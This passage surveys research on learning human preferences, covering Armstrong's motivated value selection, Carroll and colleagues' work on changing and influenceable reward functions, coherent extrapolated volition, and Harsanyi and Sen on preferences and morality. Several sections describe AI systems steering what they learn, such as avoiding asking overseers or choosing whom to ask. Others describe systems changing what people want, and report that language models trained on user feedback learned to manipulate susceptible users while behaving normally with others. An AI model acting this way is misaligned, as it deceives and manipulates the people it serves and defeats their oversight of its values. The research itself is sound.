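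Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version in which human biases were good shortcuts in the environment where people evolved. They think it would be extremely difficult to apply, and that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they say is certainly false. This objection is strong against that version but weaker if people learn shortcuts during their lives to pursue their own goals. In that case, though, an observer has to know those goals to tell whether a shortcut is good.

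### Looking inside

All these results concern what an observer can infer from behaviour, so the observer might look at how the person's mind works instead. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that only one pair of cards could beat it, but Bob is betting confidently. She can fold, or call and settle the hand. She calls, either because she wants the money and thinks she will win, or because she wants to flatter Bob and thinks she will lose. In this situation, the reward functions for winning money and for flattering Bob are exact opposites.

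If Alice ran on a computer program, we could read it. The program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is over 50%, which would suggest that she wants money. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is under 50%, which would suggest that she is pursuing Bob.

This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning does represent that. A programmer could swap the labels without changing what the program does, and brains have no labels. A neuroscientist who finds activity that rises before Alice calls has to decide whether it represents hope of winning, hope of losing or plain excitement. Comparing it with her activity in other hands, such as those where she knows Bob's cards, would rule out many hypotheses. But he would be assuming that the activity means the same thing each time, and that wanting consists of this kind of activity.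 Evidence from inside the head can separate hypotheses that behaviour can't, which no other proposal here does, but it still needs a prior to connect brain activity with what the person values.

### When a learner gains by steering what it learns

A further problem for a machine that acts while still learning is that its actions can affect what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. A machine gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which function is right.

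If the machine asks the programmers, it will then do whatever they say. If it makes the drone's mistake and judges the results by its present average, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, while not asking is worth 1.5 because the machine would go straight to the three deaths. Dewey's formula corrects this by using the probabilities the machine will have after the answer. A cake is then worth 1 if the programmers say "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if they say "death", so asking is worth 2 on average.

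But if the machine can already predict that they will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, for a single cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5. By Dewey's formula, the machine does better if it doesn't ask. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would score higher by asking, and would accept some loss to get the answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. A machine that could predict people well might choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or phrase the question to get the answer that was easiest to satisfy.

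What has gone wrong is that the machine can predict how its values will change but hasn't changed them yet. A good Bayesian never does this with facts. If she knows that tomorrow's news will convince her of something, she should be convinced today. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

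The machine can still learn. Its probability for cake may go from 50% to 0% or 100%, as long as it considers the two changes equally likely.

Armstrong shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of whatever is easier, which is worth 1.5 on average. Now someone reliable offers to tell it that the right option is the harder one. It would then make only one, worth 1, so it does better not to listen. Cake and death each still have a 50% chance of being right, so the condition holds. But if cake turns out to be easy, listening will have reduced its probability from 50% to zero. The full condition therefore has to hold given any fact f:

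E[P(u is correct | f, a)] = P(u is correct | f)

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives another case that meets the first condition but not the full one. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for white's victory stays at 50%, but the reward becomes much easier to get, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The arrangement violates the full condition because, if the coin toss makes the agent play white, the probability that it is rewarded for white's victory changes from 1 to 0.

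They also describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent recommends. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she chooses her own goal by choosing whom to ask. If there is also a penalty of 2 for asking her mother, she would score 2 more by asking her father, whichever goal is right. But she ends up with 8 if she asks her mother and 1 if she asks her father, so she asks her mother despite the penalty.

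If the parents always agree, the child can't do this, because asking either parent only reveals an already settled fact. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. They also present a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Somebody still has to decide which facts determine the reward function, and nothing in the definition shows that the parents' opinion is a good choice.

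In his 2015 paper, Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. He instead proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever it switches from one utility function to another, it receives a constant equal to the difference in expected utility. If it expected 10 from the old function and expects 4 from the new one, it gets 6, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But this agent doesn't prepare for values it will have later. If Ana's assistant were about to learn how much she values evenings with her father, it would still fill them with overtime for a slightly higher salary.

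Similar reasoning applies to people who are uncertain about their own values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under quite general conditions it is worth refining one's values before acting, provided that one can't predict which way they will change. If Ana expected a week's thought to make her keener to move, she should be keener now. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. But the basic model gives each person a complete ranking of all possibilities, described in as much detail as one likes, so it fits the arborist, who had wanted the seeds all along, better than it fits someone who has no ranking until she makes one.

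Even a learner that can't gain by steering its learning may gain by changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that could alter what someone wants, such as by drugs or propaganda. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that Ana's present values count, and 1% to the hypothesis that, if it altered her, her new values would count instead. If the machine leaves her alone, her life scores 0.600 under either hypothesis. If it makes her want something very easy to provide, her life scores 1 by her new values and 0.598 by her old ones, for a probability-weighted average of 0.602, so it alters her. This doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis, so Armstrong's condition doesn't prevent it.

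*Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing any design by asking whether the machine would expect to gain by pressing a button that rewrites people's brains. Designers could make sure it wouldn't by giving zero probability to values the machine has caused. But if Ana moved to a new city on her assistant's advice and came to love it, the assistant would then have to disregard that love.

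## Deciding which of a person's preferences count

If Ana moved and came to love the new city, her new preferences would conflict with her old ones. People can also have conflicting preferences at the same time. A smoker wants a cigarette and wants to quit, and a generous person who inherits money wants to give it away and wants to be rich. An assistant that has to act on a single ranking for each person needs a way to decide which preferences count, and how much.

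The smoker wants a cigarette but would be glad to lose the craving. That second wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. The generous person may be content to have both of his wishes. If the assistant always deferred to meta-preferences, it would help the smoker quit, but that rule wouldn't determine what to do with the inheritance. It would also serve some people badly. A man brought up to think dancing is shameful may wish he didn't enjoy it, and a friend might reasonably give more weight to his enjoyment than to that wish.

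### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers count a person's idealised preferences, meaning what she would prefer with better information, reasoning or reflection, instead of her actual ones. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test that he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available information that bears on a desire, without anyone praising, rewarding or pressuring her. If the desire survives, it is rational. Brandt idealises only the person's exposure to facts and logic, so his test counts a craving as rational if no amount of information can dislodge it. Many smokers, for example, know the risks very well and still want to smoke.

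In 1986, Peter Railton idealised more of the person, imagining her with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited imagination, and no mistakes in reasoning about how to get what she wants. He also changed the question to what this improved self would want her actual self to want if she were about to be in the actual self's position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead.

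Railton's question makes a difference for Ana. If she knew everything about the new city, she would have no reason to visit before deciding, but she could still want the actual Ana to visit. Similarly, a version of the smoker without the craving would have no use for nicotine patches, but could want the actual smoker to buy some.

Both accounts rely on the informed self being a good adviser, but David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) gave reasons to doubt this. Learning changes people, so someone who had vividly taken in every life open to her might end up with a temperament that the original person would dislike. Rosati asked why the original person should then care what the informed self wants. Sobel pointed out that the informed self might regard the actual person's life as we might regard our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

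Railton's condition that the adviser is about to take the actual person's place gives her a stake in the outcome, but she may still despise that person's position. Idealising less seems more promising. Tony, who wrongly believed his favourite pizzeria was closed, needs to learn only that it is open, and he will recognise the result as what he wanted all along. The more an observer corrects, the less he can rely on the person to recognise the result in this way.

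Sobel's other objection is that no single point of view can include every kind of experience. To compare two lives properly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lives them one after the other, the first may change what the second is like, because some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, part of what it is like to stay with one's father for ten years is not knowing how the other life would have gone, and she would know that if she had already lived it. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she remembers several people's verdicts, each shaped by the life that person led, and still has to decide between them. Rosati added that how well someone can appreciate a life depends on her personality. No personality is suited to appreciating every life, and a self without a personality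 would have no point of view.

People regularly compare lives they haven't led, and often do it sensibly. Ana can talk to colleagues who moved and to others who stayed. This supports relying on partial information, but an observer who stops short of full information has to choose where to stop. If Ana would stay after talking to five colleagues, move after ten and stay again after twenty, there is no obvious reason to call any one of these her real preference.

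### The rational agent inside

Economists have a more modest version of the same idea, which Hausman calls preference purification. When a person's choices are inconsistent, economists treat some of them as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The person's welfare then consists in getting what these purified preferences favour.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes every person has an inner rational agent with orderly preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell of hunger, inattention and habit that distorts what the agent does. They object that economists explain the errors but take the rationality for granted, and that nobody has a psychological theory of the inner agent.

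In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already owned a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students choosing between a mug and money put it at $3.12. Ownership seems a poor reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, so something has gone wrong, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. It is hard to see how the time of day could justify the difference, but this doesn't show which snack is the rational choice.

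Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Customers who pay more than they need to for the same electricity are making a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by cost, but there is no such ranking for apples and Mars bars.

They find a related difficulty in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want planners to "nudge" people towards better choices. In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, cafeteria customers choose whatever is displayed most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler infer that these customers have no well-formed preferences, so the cafeteria's director may as well promote the healthy food. But they also say that nudges should make people better off as judged by themselves, and the director can't consult the customers' judgement about lunch if they don't have a settled one.

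Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health but occasionally binges on sugar and regrets it. We can work out from her other attitudes that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that some part of her mind has already done the reasoning. In *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), his critics acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack, but they maintain their objection.

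A defender of purification can develop Hausman's reply by treating rationality as a set of requirements on how attitudes fit together, as Broome does. Purified preferences are then whatever preferences the person would have if hers met the requirements, regardless of how her mind produced them. This avoids the unsupported psychology, but usually there are several ways to meet the requirements. The paradox discovered by Maurice Allais is a clear case:

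| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer the first gamble to the second and the fourth to the third. This violates the independence axiom, because the second pair differs from the first only in replacing an 89% chance of $500,000 with an 89% chance of nothing. A person can become consistent by switching to either the third gamble or the second, and the axiom doesn't favour either change. Hausman's example works because the woman's regret and her concern for her health support the same choice. The generous heir has no regrets, so regret can't help decide which of the heir's preferences count.

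### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wanted to idealise preferences far beyond cakes and mugs. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew. Yudkowsky proposed that the first very powerful AI system should work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on it. He extrapolates people in four ways:

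- They know more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes.
- They think faster, which includes thinking better.
- They are more the people they wish they were.
- They have grown up further together, so that they influence one another as they learn.

The third condition gives meta-preferences a role they lack in Brandt's test. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If extrapolating that hope leads to a Fred who is horrified by the plan, his volition doesn't include the murder.

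Yudkowsky described three ways the extrapolation could fail to give one clear answer, and Ana's decision can illustrate them.

| Term | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable | Some ways of learning more lead her to move, and others to stay |
| Muddle | The result contradicts itself | She would resent moving if she moved, and staying if she stayed |
| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the present person | She would need years of argument before it seemed obvious |

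"Coherent" means that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and that no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand may be a good reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but not a good reason to fill our lives with them.

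If people's volitions diverge because they haven't yet made some decision, the system is supposed to leave the options open and wait. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He hesitated because a good future might horrify the judge, much as life in 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800.

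Sobel's objections are less of a problem for the proposal than for Brandt's and Railton's accounts, because the proposal allows for spread. If one informed Ana would move and another would stay, Railton's theory gives no clear answer, while Yudkowsky's system would record that her volition is spread and act with less force. That is a sensible response to disagreement, but it doesn't produce a ranking of Ana's options.

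Yudkowsky wanted people's volitions to determine how to extrapolate them, but he recognised that a system can't find out what people want without an initial definition of wanting. He allowed that different reasonable definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He also expected the initial rules to need revision. Within two days of writing the essay, he no longer wanted to build in the rules about how much agreement is required from the start, because they might force compromises that nobody could later undo.

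He was much more cautious about people who claim to know each other's volitions. He wrote that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere. If Ana's brother insists that she would want to stay if she had thought it through, but she has heard his argument and disagrees, he should accept her judgment.

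### Building a utility function out of conflicting wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't identify a person's preferences. Armstrong then proposed constructing a utility function from what goes on in the person's mind. His procedure has five main steps and starts from the preferences and meta-preferences that the person has at about the present moment, rather than from an ideal self.

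1. Collect her partial preferences. These are comparisons within her own mental models that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as being rich rather than poor. Counting them as her preferences is a normative assumption, as Armstrong says himself.
2. Fill in the gaps with short hypothetical questions. A long or unusual question could create a preference instead of revealing one, so he excludes those, and he gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.
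3. Group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations she hasn't considered. A fear of one dark alley might become an aversion to violence in general.
4. Put the results on a common scale, weight them by how strongly she holds them, and add them up.
5. Let her meta-preferences adjust the weights. If she wants to be more generous, her generous preferences count for more. A weak meta-preference needn't overrule a strong preference, so a vague wish to be respectable wouldn't cancel her love for someone unsuitable.

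Some of her meta-preferences may also concern the procedure itself, such as a wish to give simple principles extra weight, and these can change how the other steps work. The output is a single utility function for that person at that time. It excludes preferences that rest on factual errors but is not meant to improve her character, so if she is cruel, Armstrong says, the utility function will reflect that.

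The generous heir shows how much depends on the fourth step. Suppose he can give the money away, save it, or give some and save some. His wish to be generous and his wish to be rich score the options as follows:

| Option | Generosity | Wealth | Raw total | Generosity, rescaled | Wealth, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
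| Save | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we add the raw scores, he should give the money away, but if we first rescale each wish to run from 0 to 1, he should compromise. As with cake and fruit, his preferences don't fix the scale of either function, so the wishes taken separately don't determine which total is right.

After rescaling, the result depends on the weights. If generosity gets a share w of the weight and wealth gets the rest, then giving everything away scores w, saving scores 1 − w, and the compromise scores 0.6 whatever w is. The compromise wins when w is between 40% and 60%. A meta-preference for being more generous would lead him to give everything away only if it raised w above 60%, and "I want to be more generous" doesn't specify how much to raise it.

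Armstrong suggests that preferences about what kind of person to be may need a different rule, roughly that an option is only as good as its worst score. With either set of scores in the table, this rule picks the compromise, because the other two options each score zero on something. But the result depends on where each scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every wealth score leaves the person's preferences the same, yet the worst scores become 10 for giving, 6 for the compromise and 0 for saving, so the rule picks giving.

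Armstrong hopes that the person's own sense of how to trade one thing off against another will settle such questions, and often it may. But if the heir has never decided how much wealth a generous act is worth, the designers make that decision when they choose the scale.

Armstrong describes human values as changeable, easy to manipulate, contradictory and underdefined, and says that he is constructing a utility function rather than discovering one. Because the values are underdefined, a function could agree with every comparison a person has ever made and still be useless in new situations. In the discussion of his proposal, a reader said that he valued conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this value to arbitrary physical systems, because he couldn't tell which of them were conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet make that extension.

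He still wants a utility function, mainly because it is stable. He thinks a system with other kinds of goals is likely to change them as it modifies itself, or as events push it towards maximising something, so he would rather choose an adequate utility function now than let one emerge unplanned. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations. These are engineering reasons, and the first is weaker than it once seemed, since Thornley and Petersen have shown that agents with incomplete preferences can often avoid exploitation without becoming utility maximisers. Neither reason suggests that the heir had a complete ranking before the procedure produced one.

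Another practical difficulty is that people tend to reject values that someone else announces to be theirs. If a machine told the heir that he really wanted to give away 55% of the money, he might refuse for that reason alone. Armstrong considers involving people in the construction so that they accept the result. He also suggests that if designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the machine to manipulate the person subtly towards it. A reader replied that it would be better to let people overrule the machine, because they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader seems right, especially since the procedure's second step is designed so carefully to avoid influencing anyone.

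### When preferences change

Fixing someone's preferences at one moment leaves open what to do when they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant always follows the earlier request, Alice can bind her later self for good, but if it always follows the later one, nobody can use an assistant to resist temptation.

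The problem gets worse if the assistant can influence what Alice will later want. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may find that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. She ends up eating burgers every day and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues give a person a different reward function for each state of mind θ, where θ includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. The system's actions can change θ. A designer then has to choose whose reward function scores each step. Scoring every step by the person's state of mind at that step gives

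Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is what the system does. Replacing θₜ with θ₀ throughout scores everything by her initial state of mind, and replacing it with her last state of mind scores everything in retrospect.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He rates being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards, and doing nothing scores 0. If the system scores each step by Bob's current view, showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that uses his final view would convert him even if it had only one step, because Bob would approve once he believed. A system that uses his initial view would leave him alone if he began as a non-believer. If he began as a believer, it would keep him one,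 and would convert him again if he ever stopped believing.

Relying on a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would later value each step at −10.

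They compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she has at the end | Permits any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial | Those she had at the start | Can block good changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them |
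| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic | Those she has at that step, with no planning ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

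Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in the privileged row, since it judges everything by what people would want after extrapolation. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system influence a person only if none of the selves she could become would prefer that it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for some selves without making it worse for others. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

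Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead won't spend months converting Bob, but it may show him clickbait, because it can't foresee that he will lose trust in its recommendations. A longer horizon removes that mistake but makes slow influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with one possible, irreversible change of mind. If a person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than the best she could have without it, a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

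These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues use them only to show that each objective can fail, not how often real systems do. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems, which count clicks as they happen, already use something like the real-time objective. Training on raters' comparisons is closer to the final objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and this may help to explain why chatbots flatter people. In a later paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. The result shows that training can produce this kind of influence without anyone intending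 it, although the users were simulated, so no person's values changed.

We also can't tell from the formal description which influence is objectionable. Suppose that instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories, the system makes him practise the piano, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same in both cases, but many people would be glad that someone had pushed them to practise. The cases differ in how the change comes about and whether Bob would accept being changed that way.

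A person's meta-preferences may cover this, but the framework cannot represent them directly, because its reward functions score what happens in a given state of mind, not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring these changes too. The framework could then represent Alice objecting to an assistant that soothed her worries about her health, but accepting the same change of mind after a doctor's all-clear.

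## From what people prefer to what is right

Alice might think everything over, free of anybody's influence, and still prefer burgers to a longer life. An assistant that knew this would know which of her preferences count, but it wouldn't follow that the assistant should order the burgers or that anyone should pay for them. Her preference is a fact about her, and a conclusion about what somebody should do needs a further premise.

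The most modest premise concerns only a person's own good. In a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, John Harsanyi argued that a person's own wants and preferences must be the final test of what is good or bad for them. He called this principle preference autonomy. But what is good for one person may be bad for another, so the principle doesn't determine what is right. Anyone who wants to derive what is right from preferences has to add something, which may be a moral judgement that doesn't come from preferences.

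### Harsanyi's two orderings

Harsanyi held that each person has two preference orderings. Personal preferences guide her everyday behaviour and usually favour herself, her family and her friends. Moral preferences guide her thinking only when she makes herself take an impartial view, which he thought might be very rare.

In his example, a millionaire has a personal preference for capitalism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid official. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of occupying every position in each. He may know his own position, but he has to try to disregard it.

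Suppose Ana and two colleagues, Ben and Carla, can arrange the pharmacy's night shifts in either of two ways, with these utilities:

| Rota | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla work all the nights | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All three share the nights | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ana personally prefers the first rota. To find her moral preference, she imagines an equal chance of being any of the three. Her expected utility is then the average of everyone's:

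W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Sharing has the higher average, so she morally prefers it. She has to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their shifts, so if Ben enjoyed working at night, his numbers would differ. The calculation also needs a common scale for different people's utilities, as does the similar formula that Harsanyi derived from axioms.

Under this construction, a person no longer has a single ordering, since Ana ranks the rotas one way personally and the other way morally. *Amartya Sen's commitments* reports Sen's objection that Harsanyi provides no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Two orderings are also harder to recover from behaviour. If people seldom act on their moral preferences, someone who watches Ana will mostly learn her personal ones.

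The moral ordering doesn't follow from the personal one either. Harsanyi gets it by requiring impartiality, as he acknowledged. He rejected Kant's view that reason alone requires people to be moral. In his view, rational argument can show only what a person should do if she wants an impartial and sympathetic observer to approve of her. If Ana doesn't want that, his argument gives her no reason to share the nights.

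Even people who accept impartiality may disagree about what it requires. John Rawls proposed a very similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but he gave the chooser no probabilities and judged each arrangement by its worst position. In a third rota, Carla works every night, so Ana and Ben get 10 each and Carla gets 1. The average is 7, so Harsanyi's chooser would take this rota over sharing, while Rawls's would refuse it. This looks like a moral disagreement about how far gains to Ana and Ben can justify Carla's loss, although Harsanyi called Rawls's rule a technical mistake about rational choice.

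Harsanyi applied the impartial test to general rules instead of single acts, so he also didn't think people must always do whatever comes first in the moral ordering. If people broke promises whenever this did slightly more good, nobody could rely on a promise, so he asked which rule about promises would be best if everyone knew it. Ana should then keep her promise unless doing so would cause excessive hardship, even if breaking it would raise the average a little.

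Harsanyi also allowed for free choice. If W is the social utility of the best course of action, another course with utility W′ is also permissible when W′ + V ≥ W, where V is the value of being free to choose. If an evening of volunteering scores 100, reading a novel scores 95 and V is 10, Ana may read the novel. Harsanyi didn't explain how to measure V. He also thought some duties fall outside the theory, such as the duty to admit the truth to oneself whatever the effect on social utility.

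### Preferences that don't count

Harsanyi wanted the average to leave out preferences that rest on mistakes. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic person's compulsion to wash his hands, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. To decide what a drug addict really prefers, he looked to the addict's own careful judgement, and he counted a serious attempt to stop, such as seeking medical help, as evidence.

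Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that an observer can't separate reasonable preferences from foolish ones without applying a standard of his own. His example is the biblical Naboth, who refused to trade his vineyard for a better one from King Ahab. Accepting might have been rational, but Naboth had a right to refuse. The addict who seeks help is an easier case than Heath allows, because the standard is plainly the addict's own. Naboth shows no sign of thinking his own preference mistaken, so an observer who called the refusal a mistake would be relying on his own judgment of the vineyards.

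Correcting the mistakes behind people's preferences doesn't remove cruel preferences. Suppose a bully would gain 10 units of utility from tormenting someone who would lose 8. Anyone with an equal chance of being either person would expect to gain 1, so the torment raises average utility. Harsanyi blocked this result by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He reasoned that our duties to others rest on goodwill and human sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice.

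We could try to derive Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences from preferences themselves. People who didn't know which member of society they would be might prefer a society that ignores malicious wishes, because fewer people would then cultivate them. But they would also have to count the bullies' enjoyment, and if it were great enough, they would prefer a society that satisfies those wishes. Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't depend on how much the bullies enjoy themselves. He includes it in the goodwill that his theory assumes, which is a moral premise. It's a good premise, but it means he can't claim that preferences alone determine which outcomes are better.

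Applying the exclusion requires further moral judgements. If Carla resents Ana for never working nights, her resentment may be mere ill will or a fair complaint. To find out, we would have to know whether the rota is fair, which we were supposed to learn from the moral ordering. Harsanyi admitted in a footnote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward, and that he didn't have one.

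Some preferences seem to deserve less weight even though they aren't malicious. In their introduction, Sen and Williams imagine a man who doesn't want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that a woman should not read it, perhaps because he sincerely wishes to protect her. They argue that his stronger desire needn't be the more important one, because what she reads is her own business. They also suggest that something can be valuable without anyone desiring it. People under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom, and excluding bad preferences can't add a preference that nobody has.

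Concern for others creates a different problem. If Carla's mother wants Carla to have free evenings for Carla's own sake, those evenings raise both women's utilities. Carla therefore counts for more than Ben, whose parents are dead. We could remove this effect by excluding people's unselfish wishes as well, but then the average would leave out much of what people value.

### Sen on commitment

Sen thought Harsanyi's two orderings were too few. *Rational Fools* distinguishes two ways people depart from self-interest, which Sen calls sympathy and commitment. If the thought of torture makes a woman feel ill and she campaigns against it, she acts from sympathy, because success would make her feel better. If torture doesn't affect her own welfare but she campaigns against it because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. A clear sign of commitment is that a person chooses an option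 she expects to be worse for her than another available one.

Economists can account for sympathy by letting Ana's utility rise with her father's comfort. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, calls sympathy "less seditious" than commitment for this reason, although he finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's essay, a feeling and a motive for action. Commitment breaks the link economists had relied on between what a person chooses and what is good for her.

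Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he should be content with it. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one.

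To represent commitment, Sen proposed rankings of rankings, or metarankings. Suppose Ana ranks her options in three ways:

| Basis of the ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own interests | Move | Compromise | Stay |
| Her interests and her sympathy for her father | Compromise | Stay | Move |
| Her promise | Stay | Compromise | Move |

She might think it best to act on her promise, next best to act on sympathy, and worst to act on her interests alone. If she can't bring herself to stay, she can still conclude that acting on sympathy would be better than acting selfishly. A single ranking of the three options can't record this, because it contains only her final verdict. A metaranking could have gaps if she couldn't decide between her promise and her sympathy.

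Metarankings still don't let us derive obligations from preferences. Sen introduced them to express moral judgements, but a cruel man could also rank his own rankings and put the most vindictive one at the top. To say he was wrong, we would need a standard from outside his metaranking.

A defender of a single ordering can reply that a commitment is just one more preference. In Hausman's sense of "preference", Ana's preference already reflects her promise, so if she stays, she prefers to stay. This is a reasonable way to describe her choice, but it has drawbacks.

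The first drawback is that satisfying Ana's preferences won't necessarily benefit her if they include commitments that make her worse off. Hausman can accept this, since he doesn't define preference as self-interest, but someone who wants an assistant to satisfy Ana's preferences for her own good can't.

The second concerns explanation. If we count every motive as a preference, no action could show that someone acted against their preferences. A summary of *Rational Fools* calls a related view "definitional egoism", on which people pursue their own interests simply because of how economists define those interests. In the boys' quarrel, if taking the small apple would have shown that the first boy preferred it, the second boy was right that the first had no reason to complain. To explain the first boy's annoyance, we have to say that he preferred the small apple only if he was the one choosing,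 which is an indirect way of referring to politeness.

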